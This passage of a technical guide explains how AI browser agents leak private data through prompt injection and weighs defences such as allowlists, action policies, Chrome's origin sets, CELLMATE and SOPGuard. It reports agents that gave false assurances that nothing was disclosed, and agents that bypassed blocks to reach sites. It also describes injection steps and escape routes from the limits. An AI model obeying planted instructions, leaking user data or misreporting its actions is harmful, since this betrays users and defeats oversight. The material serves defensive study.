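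With INJECTION alone, an attacker can make the agent give a false answer. In one test, an injection got an agent to claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. INJECTION and CTX_OUT together can leak the conversation. Adding CTX_IN lets the attacker reach private data on other sites, because the agent can open a page where the user is logged in and then send out what it finds. The session confusion attack described earlier combines INJECTION with REV_CTX_IN.

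An injection can expose private data that was already in the agent's history. If the agent read an invoice on Monday and a planted comment on Wednesday, the attack needs only the comment and a way to send the invoice out. Blocking the agent from opening the billing site on Wednesday would be too late to protect that invoice.

Sometimes the private data and the planted text are on the same site. Trail of Bits sent a malicious direct message to an Instagram account. When the user asked for a summary of the page or the last message, the agent leaked contact names or parts of other messages. A hostile email in the "mail" tab could work the same way. A rule that only separates origins wouldn't distinguish the attacker's message from the user's other messages.

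Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, give a related example in which an agent posts confidential account information in a public comment on the same site. They argue that applying the same-origin policy to agents is therefore not sufficient, and that it isn't necessary either, because many legitimate tasks require data to move between sites. The purchasing agent, for instance, has to copy a product's name and price from "suppliers" into an order in "billing", which a rule that blocked every transfer would prevent.

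### Seven browsers in early 2026

In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested how seven browsers with AI agents handled the boundary between sites.

The researchers built web pages about a fictional person called Alice. On one page Alice liked cats, and an embedded frame from another origin added horses. A page in a second tab added koalas. They then asked each agent which animals Alice liked. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the frame. Other test pages had text and password fields, and one included a simple instruction for agents to fill them in.

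The table shows the main results. ChatGPT Atlas has two rows because it could run with or without Agent Mode, which let it act on pages.

| Browser agent | Read frames from other origins | Read tabs from other origins | Typed text when the user asked | Typed text when the page asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
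| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

A "yes" means the researchers saw the behaviour at least once. They repeated failed attempts at least three times, so a "no" doesn't prove the agent couldn't do it.

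The researchers demonstrated a complete data theft on Atlas in Agent Mode. The attack required the user to ask for a summary of the attacker's page, which contained a frame with content from another origin. Atlas included the frame's content in its summary, then entered the summary in a form that sent it to the attacker's server. The attack also worked in the other direction, where an embedded frame took content from the page around it. This version is more realistic because many sites with private data block other sites from framing them, while ordinary pages often contain frames with ads.

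Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet could also read frames from other origins and type into pages, which are the preconditions for an attack. All three refused the simple instruction on the test page, so the researchers had no working injection. But the researchers hadn't tried to develop a sophisticated one, so the refusals are weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

Claude for Chrome could also run its own JavaScript in a page, even inside a frame from another origin. In one test, it followed an instruction in a frame and changed the surrounding page, but only after the user confirmed the action. Claude for Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode could both read a password that the page displayed as dots. If the browser had autofilled the billing password, such an agent could copy it into the interaction history without the user seeing it.

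Firefox had the most restrictive design. When the user clicked "Summarize page", the browser put the text of the main page into a prompt that the user could see. The agent received nothing from embedded frames or other tabs, and it couldn't act on the page. In Edge, Copilot could read all the open tabs but couldn't type into any of them. A planted comment might still distort a summary in these browsers, but it couldn't make the agent fill in a form. These restrictions would also prevent the agent from doing the purchasing work.

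Some of the restrictions may have depended on the model's behaviour rather than the browser's design. In early experiments, Atlas in ordinary mode sometimes included text from frames, but later it consistently left that text out. Such a restriction could disappear with a model update or a more persuasive prompt.

The researchers told all seven makers about the findings more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged them and sent thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a complete prompt injection attack. Anthropic, Perplexity and Mozilla hadn't replied when the paper came out.

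The paper recommends that users avoid these browsers for now. On the study's website, updated in April 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner instead advise caution, especially with Claude for Chrome.

Stan reported in July 2026 that OpenAI would close Atlas on 9 August and move its agent features into the ChatGPT desktop app (*OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*). MediaPost reported that some features were also moving to a Chrome extension (*OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes*, 2026). The results for Atlas may not apply to these replacements, which need their own tests.

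### SOPBench and its leak rates

The University of Washington tests showed which leaks were possible, but not how often they would happen. Many security tests can't measure this either. According to *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026), benchmarks that clear the agent's context between tasks can't detect data that the agent carries from one task to the next.

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called SOPBench that keeps the interaction history across two sites. A typical attack test works like this:

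1. The user asks the agent to do an ordinary task on a source page, such as an online bank or pharmacy. The task requires the agent to read private information.
2. The user then gives the agent an ordinary task on a page from a different origin, such as replying to a comment. The researchers have planted an instruction there to disclose the private information.
3. The researchers compare what the agent writes with the information that the attack was meant to obtain. They count only an exact match as a leak.

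The benchmark has 10 categories of source page: e-commerce, banking, airlines, email, calendars, messages, HR portals, documents, insurance and pharmacies. The five kinds of destination are X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Most of the pages are artificial copies, so no real user's data was at risk.

Wang and colleagues tested five systems with a total of six models. They ran each of the 50 combinations of source and destination 100 times on the three open-source systems, VisualWebArena, SeeAct and BrowserOS, but only three times on Comet and Atlas, which they had to test by hand. Three runs are too few to compare individual combinations, but combining them by destination gives 30 runs for each. The table shows these combined results for Atlas and for Comet with two of its three models.

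| Destination | Atlas, GPT-5.5 | Comet, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Comet, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 19 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Discord | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| GitHub | 12 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Reddit | 20 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Google Forms | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| All destinations | 99 of 150 (66%) | 92 of 150 (61%) | 100 of 150 (67%) |

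Google Forms had the highest rates, probably because the attacker could own the whole page. A form's owner can ask for private information in another required field, while an attacker on Reddit has to get the agent to post it in a public comment. Supplier websites often have quote and registration forms, so this result is particularly relevant to the purchasing example.

The difference was even larger for BrowserOS with GPT-5.4. With handwritten attacks, it leaked HR data to Reddit in only 3% of runs, but for nine of the ten source categories it leaked data to Google Forms in every run. After another model improved the attack text over several rounds, the average leak rate to Reddit rose from about 20% to just over 50%. In a smaller test with saved copies of real web pages, BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 leaked data in 40% to 98% of runs, depending on the sites.

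Comet refused a simple page instruction in the University of Washington study, but it leaked private data in about two-thirds of the SOPBench runs. Neither Comet nor Atlas in Agent Mode had read tabs from other origins in the earlier tests. That restriction didn't help in SOPBench, because the agent had already read the source page and still had its contents in the interaction history.

Newer models have come out since these tests, and Anthropic's results suggest that some would leak less often. But Anthropic used a different test, so its 3.7% rate for Opus 5 doesn't mean that Opus 5 would leak in 3.7% of SOPBench runs.

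### Leaks without an attacker

SOPBench also tested what Wang and colleagues call passive violations, in which nobody plants an instruction. The researchers put a page with private data in a frame on another site and asked BrowserOS to write a summary of the whole page in a text box. The agent copied private data from the frame in every combination they tested. The user had asked for the summary without realising that it would give the frame's content to the surrounding site.

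When the agent visited the two pages one after the other and neither contained an attack, the researchers saw no leaks. But SOPBench counts only private text that the agent writes out, so it would miss a fact that the agent revealed by choosing a particular link.

*AgentTell* measured this second kind of leak. The agent had to read a private fact about the user on one website, such as trade union membership, and then complete a task on another, such as registering for an event. It could register through the user's union or continue without naming an organisation, and both options worked equally well. The user had told the agent not to share personal details with any website.

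Across six models, the agents chose the option that matched the private fact in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions. When they had read a different fact, they chose that same option in only 1.2% of sessions, so they weren't simply favouring certain links. Each session began with a new browser profile, and the browser kept the two sites' cookies and storage apart, so the information travelled only in the interaction history.

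In 18.1% of the sessions, the agent wrote in its notes that it wouldn't share the private fact it had learned, but it still revealed the fact in more than half of those sessions. About a third of the final answers given after a leak assured the user that the agent had disclosed no personal details. Checking an agent's actions is therefore a more reliable way to find out what it revealed than reading its summary.

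The agents rarely revealed which bank or health provider the user had, but often revealed the user's occupation or subscription level. The test websites were simple and artificial, and the agents' software kept the full history, so the rates could differ on real sites or with software that removes older text.

In the purchasing example, the agent might learn from the "billing" tab that the company usually takes 60 days to pay. A new supplier's site could offer separate enquiry pages for customers who want 30-day and 60-day terms, along with a general page. If the agent chose the 60-day page, the supplier would learn before negotiations began that the company probably wants 60-day terms. This leak wouldn't require an attack on the agent, and a search for copied text wouldn't find it.

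### One invoice number in two browser contexts

Suppose the tabs "billing" and "suppliers" have separate browser contexts, but one agent works in both and keeps a single interaction history. The user asks it to check an invoice and then request a quote from another supplier.

1. In "billing", the agent opens invoice 118. The snapshot adds the invoice number, the current supplier's name and the amount to the interaction history.
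2. The agent switches to "suppliers". This context has its own cookies and isn't logged in to the billing site.
3. The quote form has a field for a recent invoice number. A planted note on the page presents the number as necessary for a quote.
4. The model finds 118 in its history and enters it in the field. The agent submits the form, and the browser sends a request like this:

```
POST /quote
Host: catalogue.example
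Cookie: visitor=82c1

product=paper&quantity=200&recent_invoice=118
```

5. The owner of the catalogue site can now read the invoice number in the server's records.

The request contains only the catalogue's own cookie. No script from the catalogue read the billing page, and no stored data passed between the two contexts. The browser handled the number as it would have if the user had typed it from memory.

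An invoice number alone is fairly harmless, but if the agent also disclosed the supplier and the amount, someone could use all three to send the company a convincing fake payment reminder.

Separate contexts still limit the damage if the agent's software prevents it from switching contexts while it works in "suppliers". The planted note can't make the agent open invoice 119, because "suppliers" has no billing login. But the note can make the agent reveal anything it has already read, which could include dozens of invoices by the end of the week.

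The order of the work also affects the risk. If the agent finishes its supplier research before it opens "billing", its history won't contain any invoices for a supplier's page to obtain. But text from the forums and catalogues will still be in its history when it starts handling payments, and an instruction planted in that text could affect what it approves.

Shortening the history is an unreliable fix because a summary may keep the detail the user wants to protect. In *AgentTell*, before reaching the second website, agents had written the private fact in their notes in 93.3% of sessions where the first task required it and in 25.5% of sessions where it didn't. Once the fact was in the notes, the agents revealed it more than 80% of the time in both cases.

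A separate interaction history for each tab would have stopped the leak in the example, because the model working in "suppliers" would never have received the invoice number. The two agents could still exchange the short order list described earlier, which has no field for invoice numbers. If the user needs one agent to work across both sites, the agent's software has to check where a value came from before sending it. SOPGuard, the defence that Wang and colleagues built, does this.

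## Limits on the sites and requests an agent may use

Software can restrict which sites the agent opens, which commands it uses and which requests its browser sends, rather than check where a value came from. If the user or the software sets these limits before the agent reads any page, an attacker who plants a comment on a page can't loosen them just by manipulating the model.

### Domain allowlists and action policies

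A domain allowlist names the sites that a browser may contact. According to agent-browser's *Security* page, the tool doesn't restrict navigation or actions unless the user turns limits on. This command limits the "suppliers" session to one catalogue and the server that holds its images:

```
agent-browser --session suppliers --allowed-domains "*.catalogue.example,images.example" open https://catalogue.example
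```

The pattern with the asterisk covers the catalogue's main address and all its subdomains. The image server needs its own entry because the list applies to the page and everything it loads or sends. If a planted comment got the agent to open an attacker's site with an invoice number in the address, the browser would block the request.

An AWS example for Nova Act, a toolkit for building browser agents, includes a function that checks the current page's address against an allowlist. This can stop the agent from working on an unlisted page, but by itself it wouldn't stop an allowed page from sending data to another server.

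Even a strict allowlist doesn't control what the agent does on the allowed sites. If the list includes a public forum, the agent could post the invoice number there, and the attacker could read it.

The list in agent-browser blocks WebSockets, connections that stay open for messages in both directions, by replacing a browser function inside each page. If the agent is allowed to run its own JavaScript, a script could restore the original function and bypass the block. The documentation recommends denying the agent that permission and adding a network filter outside the browser.

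JavaScript can be denied with an action policy, a file that lists the kinds of command an agent may use:

```
{
  "default": "deny",
  "allow": ["navigate", "snapshot", "click", "scroll", "wait", "get"]
}
```

An agent with this policy can browse a catalogue, but it can't fill in a form, upload a file or run JavaScript. Denying everything by default is safer than listing what to forbid. For example, a user might deny `fill` to stop the agent from typing, but the `press` command belongs to a different category, `interact`, so the agent could still enter text one key at a time.

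The categories describe browser commands, not their results. `click` covers both "Next page" and "Approve", so a policy that lets the agent browse the billing site also lets it approve invoices there.

The user can require confirmation for a whole category of actions with `--confirm-actions`. The tool then holds each matching command until someone approves it, and denies it after 60 seconds without an answer. An agent that tries to submit a payment overnight, when nobody is watching, would probably have to try again in the morning. Approval is also an agent-browser command, so the software around the agent has to prevent the model from running it, or a misled agent could approve its own payment.

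### Keeping the limits after a restart

During a week-long job, the browser will probably restart several times, if only because of the one-hour idle limit. If agent-browser kept the site and request restrictions only in its background process's memory, an agent that paused overnight would resume without them, and nothing would look wrong because every command would still work.

Since version 0.42.0, released on 9 November 2026, agent-browser has kept its security settings across such restarts. Suppose the user sets an allowlist and an action policy for "suppliers" on Monday.

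1. Before the limits take effect, the tool writes them to a file called `suppliers.settings`. Only the user's own account on the computer can read it.
2. On Tuesday night, the background process crashes.
3. On Wednesday, the agent's next command starts a new process, which applies the limits from the file.
4. If the file is damaged, or if other users can read it on a Mac or Linux computer, the process refuses to start and names the file.
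5. When the job ends, a successful `close` command deletes the file.

With the fourth step, a fault stops the work rather than removing the protection. Since 22 October, agent-browser has likewise denied commands when it can't read the action policy file. Before that, it carried on without the policy.

Limits on sites and requests apply to a whole browser session, so three named tabs in one session share them. If the list of allowed sites includes the billing site for the "billing" tab, the "suppliers" tab can open it too. Giving each of the three tabs its own rules requires three sessions.

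An agent that can type any agent-browser command can escape the limits by closing the session and reopening it without them, or by using a new session name that has no stored settings. The surrounding software should therefore choose the session name and security options, and let the model supply only the action. agent-browser offers this separation through its MCP server, which gives a model a fixed set of tools. Until 28 October, though, a tool argument could include an `--allowed-domains` option that overrode the server's list.

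agent-browser ignores security options in a configuration file that it finds automatically in the project folder, because the agent or a downloaded project could have changed that file. If a user puts the allowlist there, the user gets a warning, but the browser runs unrestricted. The allowlist belongs in the configuration file in the user's home directory or in a file that the user names explicitly.

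An allowlist also limits how the agent can log in. The tool rejects `--allowed-domains` together with a saved profile, a state file, the `--restore` option or a Chrome that is already running, because a page in any of these could send requests before the filter is in place. So the user can't add an allowlist to the `./mail` and `./billing` profiles from the earlier example.

One alternative is the tool's password store, which fills in the login form without showing the password to the model. The agent can then log in again after each restart, although two-factor authentication may still require a person. The other alternative is to keep the profiles and filter the traffic outside the browser, for instance at a virtual machine's network boundary.

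### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

A fixed allowlist works when the user knows the sites in advance, but Chrome's built-in agent, auto browse, chooses the sites for each task. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) reported its launch in January. Google had described the agent's planned limits, called Agent Origin Sets, the previous December.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design that gives each task two sets of origins. The agent can read pages from origins in the read-only set. It can also click and type on pages from origins in the read-writable set.

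Suppose the user asks the agent to compare paper prices in two catalogues and prepare an order on the billing site. Under the full design, the limits would work like this:

1. The planning model, which reads web pages, proposes the origins it wants to use.
2. A separate gating function decides which of them are relevant to the task. It receives no untrusted web content, so a comment in a catalogue can't address it directly. It could make the two catalogues read-only and the billing site read-writable.
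3. Chrome removes frames from other origins before the model receives the page. An advertisement inside a catalogue would still be visible to the user, but the model wouldn't get its text.
4. If the agent tries to open another origin, such as the webmail site, a model checks whether the task needs it. Chrome makes the same check when a page redirects the agent.
5. If the model writes a web address itself, a fixed rule accepts only known public addresses. This prevents the model from making up an address that contains private data, such as an invoice number.

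If the catalogues in the previous example had been in the read-only set, the agent couldn't have entered invoice 118 in the quote form. It also couldn't have requested a quote when the user wanted one. If the task requires the agent to type on a catalogue site, that site has to be writable, and the agent can then send it information from any page it has read.

The first version tracked only the read-writable set. It could keep the agent away from unrelated sites, but it had no separate category for sites the agent should only read, such as a catalogue. In tests from January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Chrome with Gemini could read frames from other origins, which is consistent with the lack of a read-only set.

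It is unclear how much has changed since then. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) says that Chrome restricts the agent to origins relevant to the task, but doesn't mention a separate read-only set. It also says that the user's browsing history now marks pages the agent opened in the background, which helps the user investigate after something goes wrong.

A code file from Chromium (2025) contains switches for several related checks, including hiding frames in screenshots and asking the user before the agent opens a new origin. One switch makes Chrome log the server's decision about a new origin without enforcing it. Another applies the new-origin check to whole sites, so approving one subdomain could also approve the others. The file doesn't give the default settings, so we can't tell from it which of these checks Chrome's users have.

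### The User Alignment Critic and confirmations

Limits on origins don't stop an agent from taking a harmful action on a site the task needs. Parker describes a second model, the User Alignment Critic, that compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can reject the action. If the user asked for a price comparison and the agent tries to change a bank account, the critic should reject the change. After repeated rejections, the agent can hand control back to the user.

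The critic receives only a description of the action, without the unfiltered page text. This makes it harder to manipulate but also less informed. If the user asks the agent to update a supplier's payment details, the critic could confirm that a change of account number fits the task, but it would have no obvious way to detect that the number came from a forged invoice.

Chrome also asks the user for confirmation in three situations:

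- Before the agent opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services.
- Before it signs in with a password saved in Google Password Manager. The model never receives the password.
- Before it completes a purchase, sends a message or does something else with serious consequences.

The first check is the most predictable because it uses a fixed list. The third requires the software to recognise a serious action, and Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause". A payment button is easy to recognise, but a button that gives another company access to an account might look like an ordinary setup step.

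### Why rules on clicks fail

Blocking the command that opens a site may not keep an agent off it, because the agent can follow a link there instead. Meng and colleagues tested such a block on the open-source agent Browser Use, after a real attack on OpenAI's Operator. In that attack, a message planted on GitHub sent the agent to the forum Hacker News, where the user was logged in, to collect the user's private email address. When the researchers blocked direct navigation to Hacker News, Browser Use searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

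The rule covered only one of the many ways to reach a page, so the agent got around it without trying to. Blocking the search result as well would still leave bookmarks, redirects and links on other pages.

Rules about which buttons an agent may click have a similar problem. A rule that forbids clicking at a certain position fails if the button moves, and one that forbids clicking a button labelled "Approve" fails if the site renames it "Continue". An attacker may also be able to change what is under the pointer after the agent looks at the page but before it clicks.

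All these routes lead to an HTTP request, so Meng and colleagues' sandbox, CELLMATE, checks the request. It is a Chrome extension that works with any browser agent, because its checks don't depend on which model chose the action or which button the agent clicked.

### The agent sitemap

A request's address and contents usually identify the action, but someone still has to list which request does what. Meng and colleagues propose that each website publish an agent sitemap, a file that gives its important requests readable names. In the Amazon examples below, a GET request asks for a page and a POST request submits information.

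| Request | Name in the sitemap | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| GET the shopping cart page | ViewCart | Allow |
| POST a change to the cart | UpdateCart | Allow |
| POST the final order | PlaceOrder | Allow up to a chosen price |

Checking requests can still be complicated, as with the rule for PlaceOrder. The order request might not contain the total price, which appears only on the checkout page, so CELLMATE copies the price from that page and keeps it until the browser sends the order.

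If the agent changes the quantity and orders immediately, the page may still show the old price, so the prototype slows down rapid commands to let the price update first. A $50 limit wouldn't stop the agent from placing two $49 orders, so CELLMATE can also count requests and allow only one.

A billing site could use the same method to separate viewing an invoice, approving it and changing a bank account. Its sitemap would have to list every request that can do each of these things. If it missed an older address that also changed bank accounts, that address would be unprotected.

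The researchers wrote a sitemap by hand for 51 of the roughly 190 functions that GitLab documents. They compare the work to writing documentation for programmers, and a site's own developers could do it more easily than outsiders. But a company that uses a small invoicing service can't make that service publish a sitemap.

### How CELLMATE chooses a policy

Once a site has a sitemap, its developers or another trusted party write small policies such as "view the cart" or "buy up to a chosen price". CELLMATE then selects the policies for each task:

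1. A language model reads the user's request and names the sites it requires. If the request is "buy a coffee maker on Amazon", the answer is Amazon. If it is just "buy a coffee maker", the agent gets no access until the user names a site.
2. For each site, the model reads the request and the descriptions of the available policies. It chooses the smallest set that can complete the task and fills in any limits, such as a maximum price.
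3. The user sees the selected policies in a dialog and can change them before approving.
4. The extension checks the agent's requests against the approved policies. The permissions stay the same until the user changes them.

The model that chooses the policies never reads the pages the agent will visit, so a comment planted on one of those pages can mislead the agent later but can't add to its permissions.

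Meng and colleagues tested the second step on 209 tasks. The first three columns show how often the model chose exactly the right policies. For the 32 retail tasks with required values, the last column shows how often it also filled in all of them.

| Model | Retail, 149 tasks | Travel, 36 tasks | Version control, 24 tasks | Policies and values, 32 retail tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.6% | 94.4% | 95.8% | 84.4% |
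| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.3% | 97.2% | 100% | 81.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.3% | 100% | 95.8% | 96.9% |

The results for choosing policies were all above 94%, but the values were harder to get right. In one typical error, the user asked the agent to put a hair dryer in the cart and then change the quantity to three, and the model left out the initial quantity. Newer models may do better.

Adding an unnecessary policy is more dangerous than leaving out a needed one, because the task works normally and the extra permission remains available to an attacker. If the model leaves out a needed policy, the agent can't finish and the user notices. The approval dialog is the chance to catch an extra policy, but only if the user reads and understands the list.

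The accuracy also depends on clear requests. The researchers rewrote vague tasks to make them specific, and "handle this week's purchasing" would be too vague to choose permissions well. The prototype is designed for single requests, so it would make sense to divide the week's work into smaller tasks. The agent then wouldn't need permission to prepare Friday's payments while researching suppliers on Monday.

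### What happened in the WASP test

Meng and colleagues tested the enforcement with WASP, a benchmark for prompt injection against web agents. Its ready-made attacks succeeded less than 17% of the time against OpenAI's o1 and less than 7% against the other models, which made them too weak for a useful test. So the researchers assumed the attacker had already taken over the agent and wrote scripts that carried out the attacker's actions directly.

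The user's tasks were to comment on a GitLab issue or upvote it. CELLMATE chose permissions to read and write issues. The 12 scripts tried other actions, such as stealing access tokens, deleting projects and adding the attacker as a collaborator, and CELLMATE blocked all 12.

Since the scripts didn't depend on fooling a model, a more persuasive injection wouldn't have changed the outcome. But all 12 attacks required an action outside the policy. An attacker could instead have used the permission to comment, for example by making the agent post private information in the issue. CELLMATE wouldn't have stopped this, because it doesn't check what a permitted comment contains. The researchers left out WASP's Reddit tasks because most of the attacks there also consisted of posting harmful comments.

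CELLMATE added a small delay. A test with 11 page loads took 13.93 seconds without it, 14.94 seconds with a sitemap of 100 entries (7.25% longer), and 16.02 seconds with 300 entries (15% longer). An agent usually spends much longer waiting for its model.

CELLMATE doesn't inspect WebSocket messages, which some sites use for live updates. Another extension with the right permissions could also interfere with CELLMATE. Building CELLMATE's request check into the browser would prevent that interference, but it still wouldn't cover WebSocket messages.

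### Limiting buttons without a sitemap

*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, July 2026) describes a defence that works without the website's cooperation. The defence assesses each button and link by its place in the page's structure rather than its position on the screen.

A web page is made of nested elements. A "Delete account" button, for example, might be inside an "Account settings" section. For each button, Prismata gives a language model only the user's task, the button and the elements that contain it. If the task is to order a bow tie, the model should disable "Delete account". A malicious product review elsewhere on the page can't influence the decision, because the model doesn't receive it.

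The weak point is a button inside text that an attacker wrote. Prismata tries to detect such text by working through the page from the outside in, so a heading such as "Customer reviews" can mark everything below it as untrusted before the model reads any review. In a sample of more than 1,500 popular websites, only about 0.1% of the paths to buttons and links contained untrusted text without a sign like this to identify it.

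Prismata reduced the average attack success rate across three kinds of attack from 85.5% to 0.7%. The agent's success rate on tasks without an attack fell from 29.9% to 26.6%. The agent completed few tasks even without Prismata, so the drop could differ for a better agent.

Prismata can be used on a billing site that has never published a sitemap, but its decisions depend on a model's judgement of each button. CELLMATE's decisions are more predictable once the sitemap and policies are correct. Neither prevents an attack that stays within the task, such as a fake review that persuades the agent to choose a bad supplier.

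### Testing the limits on a consent page

Hossen's consent-page study is a useful test of these limits because the harmful action took place on a genuine page and needed only one click or one form. In both of its scenarios, the planted note was on one site and the action was on another.

In the first, described earlier, the user wanted only a summary, but the agent approved another company's access in all 53 attacks run without a defence. The approval page displayed an access code containing the word "privileged" every time, and in 10 runs it also displayed a prompt to review the request before approving it.

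In the second scenario, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide. The note contained an instruction to register a webhook, a web address to which a service automatically sends information about an account. The address belonged to the attacker, who would have received the account's billing events. All 20 attacks succeeded.

The agent's browser could open only the sites in the test, so it had a kind of domain allowlist. The list didn't help because it included the sites where the harmful actions took place. In the webhook scenario, the attacker's site didn't need to be on the list, because the agent only typed the site's address into a form, and the service would have contacted that address later.

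Hossen also tried a written instruction telling Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorise access and that page text was untrusted. The agent still approved access in 7 of 10 attacks. On another version of the pages, which had labels such as "untrusted" in the code and more familiar wording, only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded. A developer who tested the instruction only on the second version would have thought it worked well.

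The effective defence was a check on the service's server. Before the agent started, the server received a list of exactly what the user's task authorised, such as access for one named company to one named account. It rejected everything else. In 70 attack runs with this check, the agents sent 103 forbidden requests, sometimes trying again after a rejection, and none succeeded. In 73 other runs where the task authorised the action, the server accepted it every time.

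Checking the exact account was important. In one variation, the user authorised access to an archive account, but the page requested access to the main one. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the wrong account in all five runs, while GPT-5.5 didn't try in any of its eight. A rule that checked the company but not the account would have let Haiku's requests through.

The next table applies the defences to both scenarios. Hossen tested only the server check, so the other rows are inferences from how each limit works.

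| Limit | Approving access, when the user wanted a summary | Registering a webhook, when the user wanted setup work |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist with only the page to summarise or the guide | Blocks it | Blocks it, but also blocks real setup work |
| Allowlist with both sites | Allows it | Allows it |
| Chrome's origin check | Should block it, since a summary doesn't need the second site | Probably allows it, since setup needs the settings site |
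| User Alignment Critic | Should reject it | Might accept it as setup work |
| CELLMATE, if the site has a sitemap | Blocks it, since the task doesn't include approvals | Depends on whether the policy restricts the webhook address |
| Server check against the user's task | Blocked in every test | Blocked in every test |

The second scenario is harder because the user delegated the kind of action without specifying the address. CELLMATE could block it with a rule that accepts only an address from the user's request. Since this request contained no address, the agent would have to stop and ask for one. The server check has the same drawback, and it would reject a legitimate address that appeared only in the guide.

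The server check also requires the service to recognise an agent and receive the list of permissions through a channel that web pages can't change. A company can arrange this for its own systems, but ordinary websites don't normally offer it. In the tests, a simple program produced the list from requests in two fixed forms, so the results don't show how accurately software could produce it from free-form requests.

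A confirmation dialog might have stopped both attacks, but the agent's explanation could mislead the person deciding. When the server blocked the approval, the agent's final answer still listed approving access as a next step in 49 of 53 runs. The dialog should show the company, account or webhook address taken directly from the request, because the agent's description alone could repeat the attacker's argument.

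### Rules for the three tabs

For the purchasing job, the user could give "suppliers", "mail" and "billing" separate browser sessions with these rules:

| Tab | Sites | Allowed | Ask the user first | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "suppliers" | Chosen catalogues and forums, and the servers their pages need | Read pages and follow links | Send a quote request | Upload files or open the mail and billing sites |
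| "mail" | The webmail site | Read messages and save drafts | Send a message | Change forwarding or recovery settings |
| "billing" | The invoicing site | Read invoices and prepare payments | Upload an invoice | Approve payments, change bank details, grant access or register webhooks |

An allowlist can enforce the second column. If an attacker planted a comment to make the agent open the billing site in "suppliers", the browser would block the request even if the user had once logged in to billing from that browser by mistake. The "mail" browser also couldn't open a password-reset link for the billing site. But a misled agent could copy that link into "billing", where the site is allowed, so the surrounding software has to stop the agent from switching sessions.

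The other columns need different tools. For "suppliers", an action policy could allow only reading, clicking and filling in forms. With `--confirm-actions fill`, a person would have to approve the text before the agent typed it into a quote form. The agent could still put an invoice number in the address of a catalogue search. The safest remedy is the separate interaction history described earlier.

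For "mail", agent-browser can't distinguish a click on "Send" from a click that opens a message. The user could require confirmation for every click, but after approving dozens of harmless clicks, they could easily approve a bad one by habit. A request filter such as CELLMATE could require confirmation only for sending, if someone wrote a sitemap for the webmail site. Without a sitemap, the user could let the agent read copies of the relevant messages but send the replies themselves.

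For "billing", the strongest protection is the restricted account described earlier, provided it also can't grant access or register webhooks. The site's server then enforces the last column on every route, including an old address that a sitemap missed or a button that a model misjudged. An allowlist for the session adds protection against sending invoices elsewhere:

```
agent-browser --session billing --allowed-domains "*.billing.example" --confirm-actions upload open https://billing.example
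agent-browser --session billing auth login billing
```

The second line logs in with a password the user saved earlier under the name "billing", in place of the saved profile that the allowlist would reject. If the invoicing site loads scripts from another company's server, the user has to add that server to the allowlist or parts of the site may not work.

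## Tracking where data came from

An allowlist and an action policy don't check whether the number in a quote form came from the catalogue or an invoice. If the user lets the agent fill in forms on the catalogue site, both will permit the entry "118". To detect the leak, the agent's software has to record where the number came from.

Researchers have proposed several ways to track where an agent's data came from. The simplest keeps one record of origin for the whole interaction history, while others keep a separate record for each piece of text or page element. The aim is to maintain a barrier between sites even after a prompt injection succeeds. Several of the browsers that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested lacked such a barrier.

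### One list of origins for the whole history

Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. The software would list every origin whose content has entered the interaction history and check the list before each request:

1. If the list is empty, the agent may send requests anywhere.
2. If it contains one origin, the agent may send requests only to that origin.
3. If it contains several, the agent may not send any requests, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model's output.

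Each file counts as a separate origin. A web search counts as several because its results contain text from many sites, so the agent may search only while the list is empty.

The purchasing job runs into these limits almost immediately:

| What the agent does | Origins on the list | Where it may send requests |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the task | None | Anywhere |
| Opens the inbox in "mail" | Webmail | Webmail only |
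| Tries to open a catalogue in "suppliers" | Webmail | Webmail only, so the catalogue stays closed |
| Opens a PDF invoice attached to an email | Webmail and the PDF | Nowhere |

After the last step, the agent can't even reply to the email. Starting with a web search wouldn't help, because the results would add several origins to the list and the agent couldn't open any of them.

The rule suits short tasks on one site, or an agent that keeps a separate interaction history for each tab. It would be fairly easy to enforce correctly because it doesn't depend on labels from websites or a model's judgement. It would also stop leaks that involve no copied text, such as choosing the enquiry page for customers with 60-day terms, because an agent that had read the invoices couldn't visit the supplier's site.

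The rule doesn't protect data within a site. In the Instagram attack described earlier, an agent that could type on the page could have sent the stolen messages through Instagram's own chat. Trail of Bits presents the rule as a long-term idea that still needs research.

### SOPGuard

SOPGuard, which Wang and colleagues built into the browser BrowserOS, records origins for each piece of data. Its database might look like this after the agent has read an invoice and a catalogue page:

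```
id  text                 origins                      derived from
1   Invoice 118, £240    https://billing.example      -
2   Paper, £220          https://catalogue.example    -
3   Saving: £20          both of the above            1, 2
4   118                  https://billing.example      1
```

If the agent then tries to enter the invoice number in the catalogue's quote form, SOPGuard works as follows:

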